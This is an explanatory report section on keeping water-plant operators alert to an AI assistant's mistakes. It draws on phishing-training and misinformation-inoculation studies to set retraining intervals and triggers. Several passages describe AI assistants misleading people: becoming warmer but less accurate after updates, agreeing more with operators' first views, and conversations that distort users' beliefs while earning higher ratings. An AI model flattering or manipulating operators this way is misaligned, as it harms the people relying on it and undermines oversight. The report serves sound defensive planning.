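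Lesson design may still matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 university staff. People who clicked on one email and saw its lesson clicked on the next email 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and seeing the lesson still seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson explained the emotional or mental shortcut behind the trick, or urged people to report suspicious emails. Each lesson was paired with only one email, so differences between the emails may explain part of this result.

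### Where the comparison breaks

Like these employees, an operator on shift is doing another job when a rare deceptive message arrives. For both, how convincing the message is may matter more than any lesson. The comparison is closest when an outsider poses as the shift supervisor.

The case for blanket suspicion is weaker for an AI assistant than for phishing emails. A phishing email comes from a stranger, and an employee who ignores every unexpected email loses little. The assistant is usually right and the operator uses it every shift, so distrusting everything it says does more harm. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, employees reported 7,191 real emails as suspicious, 3,531 of which were harmless. This caused little trouble because software sorted most of the reports and staff had to check only one or two a day. But a water plant that took healthy filters out of service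 at that rate would soon run short of water.

A company also needs only a few alert employees to stop a phishing campaign. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, probably at least one of them within five minutes. The company could then block it for everyone. The plant, by contrast, may depend on the one operator on duty.

In other respects, the plant has an advantage. It can give every operator paid simulator time, whereas embedded phishing training reaches only those who click. Operators can also use the plant's instruments to find the correct answer. The phishing experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on a short online lesson, but weaker evidence against practice that ends with an instrument reading.

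Two measures in the 15-month experiment did work. Employees who saw a short warning on top of the fake emails clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 for those who saw none. The plant cannot easily copy these warnings, because they appeared on emails that really were fake, and no detector can yet identify manipulative AI that accurately. Employees also used a button for reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate throughout, and those who were told they had been right reported more. The plant therefore has reason to make checking easy, for instance with a second meter, and to tell operators when one of their samples reveals a mistake.

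### How fast the effect fades and what restores it

The best workplace evidence on how training effects fade comes from a German state surveying office. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) tested employees there before and after a compulsory tutorial of three to four hours on phishing and other security topics. At each point, a different group judged 20 emails, half of them phishing. Their average ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails (*d′*) was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 immediately afterwards and 1.60 four months later. After six and eight months, it was no longer significantly better than before the tutorial. The groups had only 34 to 72 people, so some benefit may have remained undetected.

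At six months, other groups also received one of four reminders, and all except a shortened text brought discernment back above its original level. Six months later, people who had seen a video or interactive examples still did better than the untrained group, scoring 1.77 and 1.96, but these scores come from only 17 and 12 people. The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, so the scores measure what they could do when paying attention, not what they did in their inboxes.

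Other results on phishing training vary widely. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) describes one experiment in which the benefit disappeared after four weeks, and another in which participants showed no benefit after 10 days but did after 63 days.

The effect of inoculation also fades. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed 11,759 people in five experiments for *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. The table gives the size of the effect in standard deviations.

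| Form of inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game about six manipulation techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 |

The results for video are not entirely consistent, because the paper also reports in its discussion that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks. Most of the fading seems to happen early, as with ordinary forgetting.

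In the last video experiment, some people saw a second video, or *booster*, after about nine days. The effect at 29 days was 0.44 with a booster that reviewed how to spot the technique, but 0.26 with one that only reminded people of the threat, which was hardly better than no booster. People's resistance also depended more on how much they remembered than on how motivated they felt. A control room poster saying that AI can mislead people would therefore probably do little. A booster should have operators rehearse what to do, such as asking a neutral question and drawing a sample.

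Tests can also act as boosters. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a 15-minute game wore off after two months, but lasted three months when people took repeated tests. All of this evidence concerns emails and misinformation. Komissarov leaves open whether such brief training is enough to prepare people for AI, and suspects that they may need longer experience with its mistakes.

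### How often to retrain

High-risk industries already retrain people on a fixed schedule. US rules have traditionally required nuclear operators to pass an operating test every year and airline captains to return for a check or simulator training about every six months. AI training would fit conveniently into this schedule, but the intervals are not evidence of how long its effect lasts, because regulators set them for the whole job, long before AI assistants existed.

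The evidence for yearly security training is weak. At UC San Diego Health, staff who had completed the annual course within the past month clicked on fake emails about as often as those whose training was more than a year out of date. A permanent benefit could also produce this pattern, but studies showing that training effects fade make that unlikely. Reinheimer and colleagues argue for reconsidering the interval in standards such as PCI-DSS, which covers payment card data and usually requires reminders every twelve months.

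The water plant could reasonably hold one short session about a month after the course, when much of the early forgetting has happened, and then one every four months. Four months is the last point at which the German staff were still clearly better than before. Each session could use the replays of past events described earlier, which test operators and make them recall the method. The full simulator exercise can be part of the plant's yearly training. Nobody has tested this schedule with AI assistants, so the plant should adjust the interval based on its own results.

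### Signs that the effect is wearing off

The effect can weaken between scheduled sessions for reasons the plant can't predict, so the plant also needs triggers for extra retraining, like the score threshold for airport screeners. The triggers below are starting points for the plant to adjust.

| What has changed | What a supervisor would see | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| A long run of good advice | Decisions on the plant's list without a sample, or with one taken after the decision | Samples missing for 10 or more of about 50 listed decisions in a quarter |
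| Heavier workload | Checks missing mainly on busy shifts | Operators skip checks twice as often on busy shifts for two months running |
| A model update | Friendlier or more forceful answers, or more agreement with the operator's first view | Before the new version goes live, if it makes new mistakes or agrees more often on past events |
| Growing distrust | Advice marked wrong without a measurement, or operators no longer asking the assistant | Operators follow at least 10 points less right advice in replays, with no fall in wrong advice followed |

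**A long run of good advice.** Singh, Tiwari and Singh had 120 people without pilot training monitor automation in a flight simulator. They became more complacent when its reliability was high and constant. In the AutoCAMS experiment, students who had seen the aid fail once kept checking it through 20 correct diagnoses, but these all came within two hours. If ten operators shared the 200 serious recommendations a year in the earlier example, each would get about 20, one of them wrong. A similar run of good advice would take about a year, giving each operator plenty of time to forget the last failure.

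The first trigger is based on operators normally taking a sample for 90% of listed decisions. At that rate, 10 or more of 50 samples would be missing by chance in about 1 in 40 quarters. If the rate falls to 70%, the trigger will detect the drop 96% of the time, but it will detect a drop to 80% only slightly more than half the time. These figures are calculated as if each decision were independent. If one operator accounts for most of the missing samples, talking to that operator makes more sense than a course for everyone.

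**Workload.** *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews experiments by Riley in which 35% of students chose to use an automated aid under normal conditions and 50% did when they were busy. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. The paper also describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which the main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the crew.

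Operators who check on quiet nights but not on busy ones still know the method, so repeating the lesson will not help much. The supervisor should first find out whether they had time to reach the sampling tap. If they didn't have time, the plant needs a closer tap, another meter or more staff. If they had time, they need to practise checking in the simulator while other alarms go off.

A vendor's model update can change the assistant's manner or its mistakes overnight. For example, it might make the assistant warmer and so less accurate, as in the experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. Operators may not complain about such a change, so their satisfaction doesn't show that the update is harmless. Komissarov cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, in which users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or choices.

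The plant should ask the vendor for notice of every update and the right to delay it. The plant can then repeat its original test on past events with the old and new versions, asking each question several times because a language model's answers can vary. If the new version makes a new kind of mistake, operators need to see examples before they encounter it on shift. If only the tone has changed, a replay in the new tone may be enough.

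Operators may also need retraining after an update that improves the assistant. If they have learned that it often mistakes a failing filter for a faulty sensor, they will keep doubting it after the vendor fixes the problem. The plant would then have to correct its warning text and show operators the new results.

### When operators stop using good advice

Distrust is harder for a supervisor to spot because it can look like diligence. An operator who samples everything and overrules the assistant every night may be neglecting other alarms or leaving healthy filters out of service. Retraining could make this worse if each session concentrates on the assistant's failures. In the German study, the text and interactive reminders helped people tell phishing from legitimate email, but they also seem to have made people more likely at first to call any email phishing. The video did not clearly have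 the second effect.

Before retraining operators, the plant should find out whether their distrust is justified by checking rejected recommendations for which it later learned the true cause. In the simulator example, the real assistant was right in 83% of its disagreements with operators. At that rate, about 25 of 30 rejected recommendations would have been right. If only 15 were right, the assistant is probably less accurate than the plant believed, and the operators have noticed. The plant should then take the problem to the vendor and restrict what the assistant may advise on until the problem is fixed.

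If the assistant is as accurate as before, operators need to see what they lose by rejecting its advice. The next replays should contain right and wrong advice in roughly the proportions operators meet on shift, and show what happened to the water supply after each rejection. The plant should also ask operators why they stopped using the assistant. Some may have lost trust after one bad night, while others may find that the protocol takes too long. If the protocol takes too long, the plant can require a sample for fewer decisions and let operators use the assistant freely for the rest.
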